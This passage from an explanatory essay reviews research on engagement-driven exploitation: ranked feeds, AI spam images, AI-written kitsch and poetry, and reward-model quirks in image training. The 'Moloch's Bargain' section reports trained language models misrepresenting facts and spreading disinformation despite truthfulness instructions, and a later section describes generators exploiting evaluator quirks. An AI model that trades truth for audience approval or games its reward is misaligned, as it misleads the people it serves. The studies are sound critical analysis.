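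Moreishness isn't always harmful in the model, because a video that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v̄ rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 2 + 0.8*p*. Her welfare then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5, where sessions last six videos. But a platform that keeps lengthening sessions will go past this point, until they reach about 13.6 videos and her welfare falls to zero.

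The model may understate how much an app can harm its user. Welfare never falls below zero because the user correctly estimates what a visit will be worth to her. If she underestimated how hard it is to stop, she would still open the app at *p* = 0.9 in the first example, watch 14 videos on average, and end up with a welfare of −4. The model also assumes that the preferences of her reflective self are the ones that count, and the equations don't justify that assumption.

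### An audit of Twitter's ranking

To find out whether something like this happens on a real platform, researchers need to know both what people engage with and what they say they want. Milli and colleagues collected the second kind of evidence from 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets the ranking program would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about each of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

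Each participant answered questions about tweets from both feeds, shown in random order, so the researchers could compare each person's answers about the two feeds. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers about the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
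| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. But ranking hardly raised how much people said they wanted the tweets, and lowered it for political tweets. This is fairly good evidence of exploitation, but it is incomplete. Twitter measured time spent on the whole feed, while stated value fell only for political tweets. The participants rated their tweets in a survey, so the audit can't show whether they would have stopped to read the political tweets they rejected.

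The effect on readers may also be temporary, since they reported how they felt about their opponents straight after reading each tweet. Milli and her co-authors cite a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that ranking had no significant effect on people's hostility to the other side. But neither study would detect the slower effect of ranking on what people write.

### Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted

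The researchers then used the survey answers to build a third feed for each participant. They gave each of her roughly twenty tweets a score of 1 if she had said she wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent, and −1 if she had said she didn't. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random.

Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

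So a user who gets what she asks for may get a more comfortable feed that is no fairer to people she disagrees with. This might be partly because the pool was small and about half of its tweets were there because Twitter had predicted engagement with them. A participant couldn't choose a polite tweet from an opponent if her twenty didn't include one. Another version of the feed broke ties by whether a tweet was hostile to the other side. It had much less hostile content and didn't show readers more tweets from their own side than the other feeds did.

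### Coins and clicks

Economists call what people say they want their *stated* preferences, and what their behaviour suggests they want their *revealed* preferences. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, measured both in the same people, young American adults who used social media for news. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and respond to them instinctively. They then each divided ten coins among eight different posts from the same categories, according to how much of each they would like in an ideal feed.

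The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, which included conspiracy theories and highly partisan pages. In the mock feed, they didn't engage significantly more with the high-quality sources.

We can't tell from this how common such a gap is, because the researchers screened out four people who didn't have one. Their criterion for a gap was also easy to meet. People qualified if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none. Ten coins split evenly among eight posts is 1.25 each, so giving a post one coin is a weak rejection.

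In the second part of the study, participants arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for one of three imaginary users, such as an 18-year-old with no settled politics. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly shuffled feeds did. They put trustworthy sources near the top and mixed left and right about as evenly as the engagement ranking did, which is more encouraging than the Twitter result.

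The two results may differ because participants on Twitter said what they wanted to see themselves, while participants here decided what would be good for somebody else. People often recommend a more balanced mix to others than they choose for themselves.

Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking as a company would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable. So wanting a high-quality feed isn't enough to produce one if the evaluator can't recognise quality.

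### Whether people mean what they say

All this evidence rests on the assumption that what people say is closer to their considered values than what they click on. One could reasonably doubt this, because people can easily tell a researcher that they want more science and less gossip, and saying so makes them look better, perhaps even to themselves. A man who has saved forty documentaries but watches comedies every evening may have learned from experience that he doesn't enjoy documentaries after work, in which case his clicks are the better guide to what he values.

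A survey answer, like a click, therefore reflects value plus a bias, though the bias may differ. Kim and her co-authors had participants choose for imaginary users partly to deal with this, since people choosing for a stranger don't have to defend their own habits. But they also intended the task to draw out judgements about what a feed *should* contain, which might be further from what the participants would be glad to have seen.

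The comparison between feeds in the Twitter audit removes part of the problem. If people exaggerate their dislike of political tweets in general, they will do so for both feeds, and the exaggeration will cancel out in the difference. It won't cancel out if they are especially reluctant to admit to enjoying angry tweets, because the ranked feed has more of those. The drop of 0.18 could then come partly from embarrassment. One could test this by asking the same people later whether they were glad to have read particular tweets, without telling them which feed each came from. That would still be a survey, but they would be judging something they had experienced rather than guessing what sort of person they would like to be.

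Clicks and survey answers have different biases, so they are most informative when they agree. If people seek something out, enjoy it and later say they are glad they did, it is probably valuable to them. When clicks and survey answers disagree, at least one is wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

### Shrimp Jesus and the supply of AI images

Image generators have made it much easier for creators to produce images for this search. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. At least 43 of them posted images of houses or cabins, 25 of children, 17 of wood carvings and 10 of Jesus. Some pages tried to send people to websites full of adverts, others offered products that didn't exist, and some seemed to be run only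 to gain followers.

The pages copied one another's formats closely. Pictures of people beside their supposed carvings or ice sculptures were captioned with some version of "Made it with my own hands". The same caption appeared on an image of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, where it makes no sense. Whoever wrote it had evidently copied a successful caption without asking why it worked. That post got 209,000 engagements.

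Several older pages that had used clickbait headlines with links to their websites switched to AI images and put the links in the comments. In an article for The Conversation, the research team writes that this improved established spammers' engagement, and suggests that people stop to look at the pictures and share them because they are so bizarre. After team members visited the pages without liking, commenting on or following anything, Facebook recommended many other AI images to them. Those who had looked at AI-generated miniature cows were shown AI images on all sorts of subjects, rather than real cows. Facebook seems to have treated the visits as a sign of interest, although the team was there for research and rather disapproved of the pages.

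Many people who responded warmly apparently didn't realise the images were fake, and congratulated nonexistent children on their paintings. They were praising a child's effort, so they would presumably withdraw that praise if they learned the truth. Other commenters recognised the images as fake and warned people about them. DiResta and Goldstein read the comments informally and didn't count how many people fell into each group.

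The large audience for AI images could come from the number posted, rather than from any special appeal. The pages drew hundreds of millions of engagements and exposures, and one picture of a kitchen had 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions. But suppose that any picture has one chance in a thousand of becoming a hit, whoever made it. A page that posts 30 a day will have a hit about once a month, while a painter who posts one a month will wait about 83 years on average. Most hits will then be AI images, even though they are no more appealing than paintings.

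Appeal is better measured by how often people respond per view, compared with other posts in the same place. The kitchen image got about one interaction for every 21 views, but there is no matching figure for ordinary photographs of kitchens. The switch from links to images isn't clear evidence of appeal either, because several of these pages also began posting more often. Some pages also had suspicious surges of followers, so part of their audience may have been fake. Facebook was also showing people more posts from pages they didn't follow. The share of feed views from such pages rose from 8% in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023, which would have helped any page that was good at attracting strangers.

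In *Crafting Synthetic Realities*, Peng, Qian and colleagues (2024) coded 3,643 photorealistic AI images posted on Instagram and Twitter in 2022 and 2023. About two-thirds contained people, and about 60% had surreal combinations, such as Pope Francis on a skateboard. These proportions show what account owners chose to post, which might reflect what amused them as much as what drew an audience.

### Generators that learn from approval

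Video feeds can work in the same way. In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched the Sora app, each with a scrolling feed of short AI-generated clips. People still thought of the ideas and typed the prompts, so someone had to notice what was popular and imitate it. The search would be more direct if a company trained the video model on watch time, because the model could then learn to produce whatever kept people watching without any creator having to notice what that was. The number of clips made would again measure supply, and would be a poor guide to whether anyone was glad to have watched them.

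In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, each of whom read two messages and picked one. The researchers then trained each model to imitate the message that the majority had chosen. In a second method, called *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict what the characters thought of each message.

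Training generally made the messages more popular. For example, with text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model about 57.5% of the time. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several problems, and the table gives the percentage with each problem before and after text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
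| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

One trained model changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80, and another wrote a pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description hadn't mentioned the material. Both did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

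El and Zou report the largest increase, 188.6%, in Qwen's disinformation, which rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. That is about 17 of 1,024 test posts before training and 49 after. In the same task, Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to about 57, while its posts became more popular. So this audience's approval can't have depended on false claims in general. Llama may already have invented so much that the posts the audience preferred were, on average, more accurate than the rest.

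Other increases are small and may be due to chance. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, but its pitches were hardly more popular after training, so there is little reason to think that pleasing the audience caused the change. The researchers compared each trained model with the same model before training, which doesn't show how much of a difference training on randomly chosen messages would make.

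A second version of the experiment used a simulated audience whose members had an age, income and education but no life story. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches again became more common, by 19.3% and 18.0% on average. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So some of these problems depend on who is judging, and a model might behave better or worse if it were trained on a different audience's approval.

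People judged only the sales pitches. They saw pairs of product descriptions, one by Llama trained with text feedback and one by the untrained model, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate the simulated audience had predicted. None of them received the product, so they could not find out whether the description they preferred was true.

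## Work that pleases at first sight but lacks depth

Someone who buys a watch because of a false description may find out when the watch arrives. A reader of a story already has the whole of it in front of her. It can still disappoint her if she goes back to it and finds less there than she remembered. People call such a story shallow, but the word can mean several things:

- More attention brings little further reward, so a second reading gives her nothing that she missed in the first.
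- The story relies on a stock emotion, one that nearly everyone already feels about the subject, such as pity for a lost child.
- Its form is conventional, with familiar images and an ending she could have predicted.
- It adds nothing to how she sees its subject.

These meanings often go together, but not always. A lullaby is conventional and relies on a stock emotion, yet a parent may be as fond of it on the two-hundredth night as on the first. Exploitation depends on a gap between how much a work appeals at first and how much people value it on reflection, so the meaning of "lacks depth" that matters most here is that the work offers no further reward.

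*Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman, 2023) describes a text that seemed worse on closer reading. GPT-4 had written an account, in Douglas Hofstadter's voice, of why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought its sentences sounded convincing at first, but when he examined them closely he found them vague, with no mention of the analogies, humour and dialogues that fill the book. He had an unusual advantage in judging the text because he knew why he had written the book.

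### Kitsch, ease and challenge

Kitsch is the usual name for art that pleases easily and offers little else. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) summarises three criteria for kitsch that the philosopher Tomas Kulka proposed in 1996. Kitsch depicts a subject that reliably triggers an unreflective emotional response, people can identify that subject instantly and effortlessly, and the work does not substantially enrich what they associate with it.

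An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet meets all three criteria for kitsch. It reminds its owner of a happy week in Paris, and it is worthless to someone with no connection to the place. The second criterion also requires some skill, because nobody could identify a toddler's copy of the *Mona Lisa*. Klinge and her co-authors note that early AI-generated work was too clumsy to count as either art or kitsch.

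In 2004, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman proposed that the more easily people take in what they see or read, the more they like it. Psychologists call this ease *processing fluency*. In experiments, people have preferred familiar symbols, typical examples of a category, clear outlines and objects seen from the usual angle.

Some people choose a difficult novel over a simple one, though, so ease can't be all that matters. In an older theory, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that liking rises with novelty and complexity up to a moderate level and then falls, in an upside-down U. If things also feel simpler as they become familiar, first impressions can differ from later ones. Suppose, for example, that a listener's liking for a tune is 10 − (*c* − 4)²/2, where *c* is how complex it feels to her, and that each hearing reduces *c* by 10%. A simple tune starts at *c* = 4 and an intricate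 one at *c* = 8.

| Hearing | Liking for the simple tune | Liking for the intricate tune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

If a listener would prefer an intricate tune only from the fifth hearing onwards, a search that relies on her choice after one hearing will discard it.

Some evidence from poetry suggests that people value challenge. *Parallelisms and deviations* compares poems with proverbs and humorous couplets. Readers gave the poems the highest aesthetic ratings, although they found them the hardest to understand. Fluency alone doesn't easily explain this, but the poems also had the most parallelism (patterns of repetition), which may have pleased readers despite the difficulty. In *Beyond the words* (Chaudhuri, Pickering and colleagues, 2024), 129 people rated 36 poems, and surprise was one of three main predictors of how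 creative they found a poem. But people can find a poem creative without liking it much. Neither study tests Berlyne's whole curve, which would require works ranging from very simple to very complex.

The same person may also want different things at different times. Klinge and colleagues describe a model by Ortlieb and Carbon that links the appeal of kitsch to a need for security and the appeal of challenging art to a need for autonomy. On this view, if someone rereads a cosy romance when she is ill and a difficult novel when she is well, the same taste is serving both needs.

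### Ten pairs of stories

Klinge and colleagues argue that training makes language models systematically produce kitsch. Learning to predict the next word favours conventional phrasing, and preference training favours whatever most people like. They add that the models have no artistic intention, though readers often find things in a text that its author never intended.

To test whether readers notice the kitsch, the researchers took ten winning stories of about 500 words each from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, summarised each story's theme in fewer than 20 words and then wrote a new story from the summary alone. In one of the originals, a man sits on a park bench with a hidden bottle and remembers being drunk in a playground, screaming his daughter's name. In GPT-4o's version, a man holds a whiskey bottle in one hand and his dead daughter's stuffed lion in the other.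 At the end, he resolves to honour her memory by changing.

In a pilot, 60 participants saw the stories in pairs, without being told who had written them, and chose the kitschier story in each pair. The overall vote was nearly even, with GPT-4o's story chosen in 50.7% of 485 votes, but answers differed greatly depending on how participants had defined kitsch in writing. In the main study, 101 new participants first picked one of four definitions and then applied it.

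| What the reader meant by kitsch | Participants | GPT-4o's story judged kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% |
| Instantly accessible | 17 | 70.6% |
| Quirky or ironic, for a niche taste | 27 | 42.2% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| All | 101 | 59.5% |

The overall figure of 59.5% depends heavily on how many readers held each definition. If all of them had defined kitsch as bad art, it would probably have been nearer 32%. The first two definitions are close to Kulka's criteria, and readers who held them judged GPT-4o's stories kitschier about 80% of the time.

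Readers also enjoyed GPT-4o's stories more, choosing them in 67% of votes, and this preference was similar whichever definition of kitsch they held. Readers who defined kitsch as instantly accessible enjoyed GPT-4o's story more 80% of the time when they judged it kitschier, and 52% of the time when they judged the human story kitschier. Klinge and colleagues suggest that people may like these stories *because* they are kitschy. However, the definition these readers chose describes a kitschy story as "skillfully written and pleasant to read". Anyone who found a story pleasant therefore had a reason to call it kitschier, so the definition's wording created some of the link between kitschiness and enjoyment.

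The study also used only one model and ten pairs of stories, so one or two unusual stories could have affected the result a good deal. A bigger problem for judging exploitation is that readers were told to answer spontaneously and could vote before they had finished reading. The 67% therefore measures immediate appeal, and nobody asked the readers a month later whether they remembered any of the stories.

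### Poems by ChatGPT

In an earlier study, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) found the same preference in poetry using ChatGPT 3.5, which is now long out of date. In the study, 696 people rated ten poems on 14 criteria. Five poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, T.S. Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and five were ChatGPT's imitations of other poets. All five of ChatGPT's poems got higher average ratings for quality than any of the human ones. As a group, the AI poems were rated significantly higher on every criterion except originality.

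Porter and Machery think people preferred the AI poems because they found them easier to understand. In a separate experiment, 1,634 people guessed who had written various poems, and about 90% of them read poetry a few times a year at most. When they explained their guesses, they wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. Many of them seem to have mistaken difficult human poems for incoherent machine output.

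The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the human poets. Porter and Machery left out each poet's ten most popular poems, and readers unused to Chaucer's fourteenth-century English may not understand his poem well enough to judge it. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) disputed the quality of the AI poems. A poetry professor quoted in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* suggested that the preference might simply be a matter of taste.

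### Readers with and without training

If ordinary readers prefer AI writing and experts prefer human writing, the experts may be noticing something the others miss, or they may like different things. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five earlier datasets covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from 17 features of the text. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly non-experts, cared about readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how themes developed and how the mood changed. But each dataset had either expert or non-expert judges, not both, so part of this difference could come from differences in the stories they read.

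Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, avoided this problem by giving trained writers and general readers the same kind of comparison. Three AI models and 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of acclaimed authors. The same 28 writers, none of whom judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

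The models first worked from instructions and examples. The researchers then *fine-tuned* ChatGPT (trained it further) on each author's complete works. In the table, odds ratios above 1 mean that readers favoured the AI passages, and those below 1 the human ones.

| AI passages and question | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted: writing quality | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Prompted: faithfulness to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
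| Fine-tuned: writing quality | 1.87 | 5.42 |
| Fine-tuned: faithfulness to the author's style | 8.16 | 16.65 |

With prompting alone, the two groups disagreed about quality, much as one would expect if general readers favor easy prose. But fine-tuning removed many of the clichés, and general readers then preferred the AI passages by a much wider margin. If the clichés had attracted them, removing them should have narrowed the margin. The AI passages may still have been easier to read than the human ones, since the researchers changed the whole style and not just its difficulty. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that general readers can enjoy less formulaic prose.

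A companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), looked at the reasons judges gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. Trained readers wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how particular images or sentences worked. The trained readers may just have had a better vocabulary for explaining their choices, but there is some evidence that experts also read differently. *Reading Russian poetry* tracked readers' eyes and found that novices sped up as they went through a poem, while poets kept a steady pace. Readers who speed up are less likely to notice things that reward closer attention.

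The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of prompted passages was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. That might be because they recognised real differences in quality, or because they had all learned the same preferences in similar workshops. General readers hardly agreed, so their average preference for AI is a poor guide to what any one of them likes.

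### Why the writing comes out this way

Klinge and colleagues say that kitsch is an almost necessary consequence of how developers train language models, but their experiment doesn't separate the possible causes.

A model trained on ordinary text is not necessarily more conventional than the people who wrote it. If "sank" follows "her heart" 60 times in 100 in the training text, and forty other words follow it once each, a model that picks words in proportion to these frequencies will write "sank" 60% of the time, just as people did. If developers restrict the model to the ten most likely words, the share rises to 60/69, or about 87%. But ordinary writing is presumably more conventional than stories that win fiction competitions, so even an unrestricted model that imitates it perfectly would look conventional beside them.

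Preference training probably makes this worse. Marco and colleagues cite work in which preference training lowered a model's "creativity index" by about 30%. The index is based on how much of a text one could piece together from phrases already on the web, so it measures original wording rather than depth. Klinge and colleagues could have tested this explanation more directly by having the same model write stories before and after preference training.

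The prompt may also be partly responsible. GPT-4o's summaries left out names and style, so the model started with almost nothing particular to the original story. For the story about the drunken father, the summary mentioned only "heartbreaking guilt and despair", a tragic loss, negligence and substance abuse. A prompt that general is likely to produce stock emotion. However, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave their models detailed content and examples of the author's style, and trained readers still strongly preferred the human passages. So a fuller prompt helps less than one might hope.

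Fine-tuning changed the trained readers' minds, so it is hard to argue that the usual training inevitably produces writing that experts dislike. Klinge and colleagues could reply that a fine-tuned model's work is still derivative because it copies a style somebody else invented. But the human writers were imitating the same authors, and readers judged them by the same standard.

### Believing that a person made it

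People might also like AI work because they think a human made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which over 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or by AI, and then named a favourite. People labelled their favourite "human" 22.1 percentage points more often than expected from other people's answers for that picture and their own overall rate of answering "human". The gap was nearly the same whether the favourite was made by AI (21.8 points) or by a human (22.4), so recognising famous paintings can't fully explain it.

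This could happen because people enjoy a picture more when they think a person made it, or because they take their enjoyment as a sign of a human maker. Chen and colleagues can't tell which, and the people who took the test were readers of one blog. But their reanalysis of Porter and Machery's data helps show how much these beliefs could matter. Among participants who weren't told who wrote the poems, AI poems scored 1.12 points higher than human ones on a seven-point scale. These participants took 61% of the AI poems to be human, compared with 55% of the human ones. Poems they believed to be human scored 0.89 points higher. Even if belief caused that whole difference, the gap of 6 percentage points would explain only about 0.05 points (0.06 × 0.89) of the 1.12-point preference for AI poems.

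Beliefs about who made a picture may matter more for its considered value. Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 37% named an AI picture as their favourite and believed that a human had made it. Some of them would probably think less of it if they learned the truth. For someone who values a picture as an expression of another person's experience, its origin is relevant, so the lower opinion she forms after learning it is her considered one.

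Several writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study were similarly surprised to learn that they had preferred AI passages. Many lost confidence in their own judgement, and some began to define good writing by the process and intention behind it. This last group may have sincerely discovered what they value, or they may have been avoiding admitting that they liked the passages.

### A lasting pop song, an empty puzzle and a first favourite

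A love song may have three chords and a chorus that anyone can sing after one hearing. It is conventional and relies on a stock emotion, but some people still love it after forty years. Perhaps they love the summer it reminds them of, as the owner of the fridge magnet loves Paris. Even then, the song has high considered value for them, and its first appeal didn't exceed what they later got from it. Someone could reasonably call the song kitsch, but it didn't exploit the people who love it.

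A difficult work can also be empty. A reader might spend a month on an obscure poem because she assumes that anything so hard must be profound, then conclude there was nothing to find. The poem isn't kitsch by Kulka's criteria, because its subject takes effort to identify. But if editors keep choosing obscure poems because obscurity impresses them, and poets keep imitating those poems, this selection exploits the editors. Experts can therefore have receiver biases of their own, so their dislike of an easy poem is not a neutral test of its depth.

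A beginner's first favourite is harder to classify. A twelve-year-old girl reads a fantasy novel about an orphan with a secret destiny and adores it. At thirty, after a hundred similar books, she finds it trite. She has learned how common the plot is, but it was new to her at twelve, and she may be glad she read it then. Her later judgement reflects what the book is worth to her now. To show that it exploited her at twelve, we would need reason to think she would have valued it less at that age if she had spent more time with it.

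### Exploitation or a different taste

An expert's low rating of a story can't show that an ordinary reader has been exploited, because the test is how the reader herself would value it on reflection. If she chose it at first sight but would have preferred a more unusual one after reading both twice, she has grounds for complaint by her own standards.

The studies of stories and poems mostly compare different readers, or different works on a first reading. None asked ordinary readers to judge the same work again after spending time with it. Their results are therefore at least as consistent with lay readers having different tastes as with exploitation. The fine-tuned passages also count against the idea that these readers can't help preferring clichés.

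Preference training could still exploit its evaluators, because it usually relies on quick comparisons. According to Berlyne's account, people may choose differently on a first encounter than they would on the eighth. If so, repeated training could make a model's stories steadily easier to like at first but less worth rereading.

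## Outputs tuned to the quirks of one set of evaluators

Suppose a company tests new crisps on a panel of twelve heavy smokers, whose sense of taste has dulled. Each month it keeps the recipe they like best and makes ten variations of it. Any panel would probably have pushed the recipe towards more salt, because most people enjoy some salt at the first bite. But the smokers keep preferring saltier crisps long after other customers would have stopped, so the company ends up with crisps that are too salty for almost anyone else to finish.

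Most people share a bias toward salt, but the smokers' preference for even more of it is an *evaluator quirk*, a bias peculiar to one panel, interface or reward model.

### Changing the evaluators

One can test for a quirk by showing the same artifacts to different evaluators. Any appeal the artifacts lose with the new evaluators came from a quirk of the original ones. If the smokers' average rating rises by 4 points over a year, but a fresh panel rates the new crisps only 1.5 points above the old ones, the other 2.5 points are due to the smokers' quirk. The remaining 1.5 points could reflect a real improvement or a bias that both panels share. Having the same people rate the crisps again after eating them for a month could help distinguish the two, but a third panel couldn't settle the question.

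Testing outputs on new evaluators goes wrong if they want something different from the original evaluators. A joke in Portuguese won't appeal to people who speak only Korean, but that doesn't mean its fans in Lisbon have a quirk. So the new evaluators should be people the search was meant to serve. The test also misses any quirk that both groups share, as it would if both were panels of smokers.

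### How a quirk gets into a reward model

Human judgements depend on who the raters are and the conditions they work under. A rater with five seconds for each pair of pictures may favour the brighter one, and a rater viewing thumbnails on a phone may not notice that a hand has six fingers. Judgements also depend on the alternatives. A garish picture may win easily if every rival is drab, and the data will record only the win, not how weak the rivals were.

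*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of image reward models collected their data in different ways. PickScore's data came from anonymous visitors to a web app, who typed their own prompts and chose the picture they preferred. For HPSv2, annotators ranked groups of pictures from ten generators, putting quality ahead of match to the prompt. For ImageReward, annotators scored each picture for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking it.

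A reward model copies its raters' preferences, including their quirks, and it can also acquire biases that none of them had. Suppose one generator draws hands correctly and happens to use vivid colours, while another draws hands badly and uses muted colours. Raters who care only about hands will nearly always pick the vivid picture. A reward model can predict their choices from colour alone, which is easier to detect than the number of fingers. It may then score a vivid picture with six-fingered hands higher than a muted one with normal hands.

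### Bright pictures and dim ones

In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of reward model affects inpainting, the task of filling in a part of a picture that the user has masked out. For each masked picture, an inpainting model produced 16 candidates and a reward model scored them. The researchers then trained the inpainting model to favour the highest-scoring candidate over the lowest. They did this with nine reward models and two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

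Training on HPSv2 gave BrushNet's pictures excessively bright lighting, too much intricate detail and unnaturally vivid colours. PickScore favoured dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. In an extended version of the study, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, had GPT-4 score the results for these three features:

| Inpainting model | Reward model used in training | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
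|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | All nine, averaged | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | All nine, averaged | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

The models trained with HPSv2 score highest on every feature and those trained with PickScore score lowest. A second vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, ranked them in the same order. The differences are large for BrushNet but only about a point for FLUX.1 Fill. These scores compare the trained models only with one another, so training with PickScore may have dimmed BrushNet's pictures or left them unchanged.

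Yuan and colleagues looked for the source of the two reward models' biases by sampling 1,000 pairs from the data behind each model and having GPT-4 score the winning and losing pictures. In HPSv2's data, the winners scored higher by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In PickScore's data, no gap was larger than 0.25. These results explain HPSv2's biases fairly well, but not why PickScore would score dim pictures higher, because the people who supplied its data seem to have been indifferent to brightness. PickScore may be roughly neutral on brightness and seem biased against it only in comparison with HPSv2.

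The study also shows how the results change with the evaluator, because the researchers scored each trained model with all the reward models and with GPT-4, which rated pictures out of 100 for looks, structure and match to the prompt. The next table shows the change in score from the untrained model on one of the two sets of test pictures. The reward models use different scales, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

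| Inpainting model | Trained on | HPSv2's score | PickScore's score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | +0.309 | +0.004 | +0.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | −0.187 | +0.121 | +3.3 |
| BrushNet | All nine, averaged | +0.288 | +0.096 | +2.8 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | +0.129 | +0.029 | +0.8 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | +0.054 | +0.014 | +0.3 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | All nine, averaged | +0.084 | +0.019 | +0.7 |

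Training BrushNet on HPSv2 greatly raised its pictures' scores on HPSv2 but barely raised their scores on PickScore. Their GPT-4 scores rose by half a point, about as much as GPT-4's scores vary between repeated gradings. Most of the gain therefore disappeared when the evaluator changed, as one would expect if the training had exploited a quirk of HPSv2.

FLUX.1 Fill's pictures kept their appeal after the change. Training on HPSv2 even raised their PickScore rating more than training on PickScore did. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the inpainting models before training. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid while FLUX.1 Fill's were plain, and brighter colours improve a plain picture but spoil a vivid one. An evaluator's quirk can therefore be harmless, or even useful, until the pictures have so much of the favoured feature that adding more no longer helps.

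### Averaging several reward models

For the averaged version, each of the nine reward models ranked the 16 candidates, and the researchers used the candidates with the best and worst average rank. If HPSv2 ranks a dazzling picture 1st and PickScore ranks it 15th, its average between these two models is 8. A well-drawn picture of ordinary brightness that both models rank 3rd has a better average.

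Averaging the scores of several reward models partly cancels out their individual quirks, as personal tastes partly cancel out over many Picbreeder lineages, but it doesn't remove biases the models share. If nine reward models had independent quirks of equal size, averaging their scores would shrink the typical quirk to a third of its size (1/√9).

In the table above, averaging scored slightly below the best choice for each inpainting model, as judged by GPT-4. Averaging is therefore useful to a developer who doesn't know in advance which reward model's quirks will suit her generator. Shen and colleagues found that, with more training data and tuned settings, averaging did better than HPSv2 or PickScore alone.

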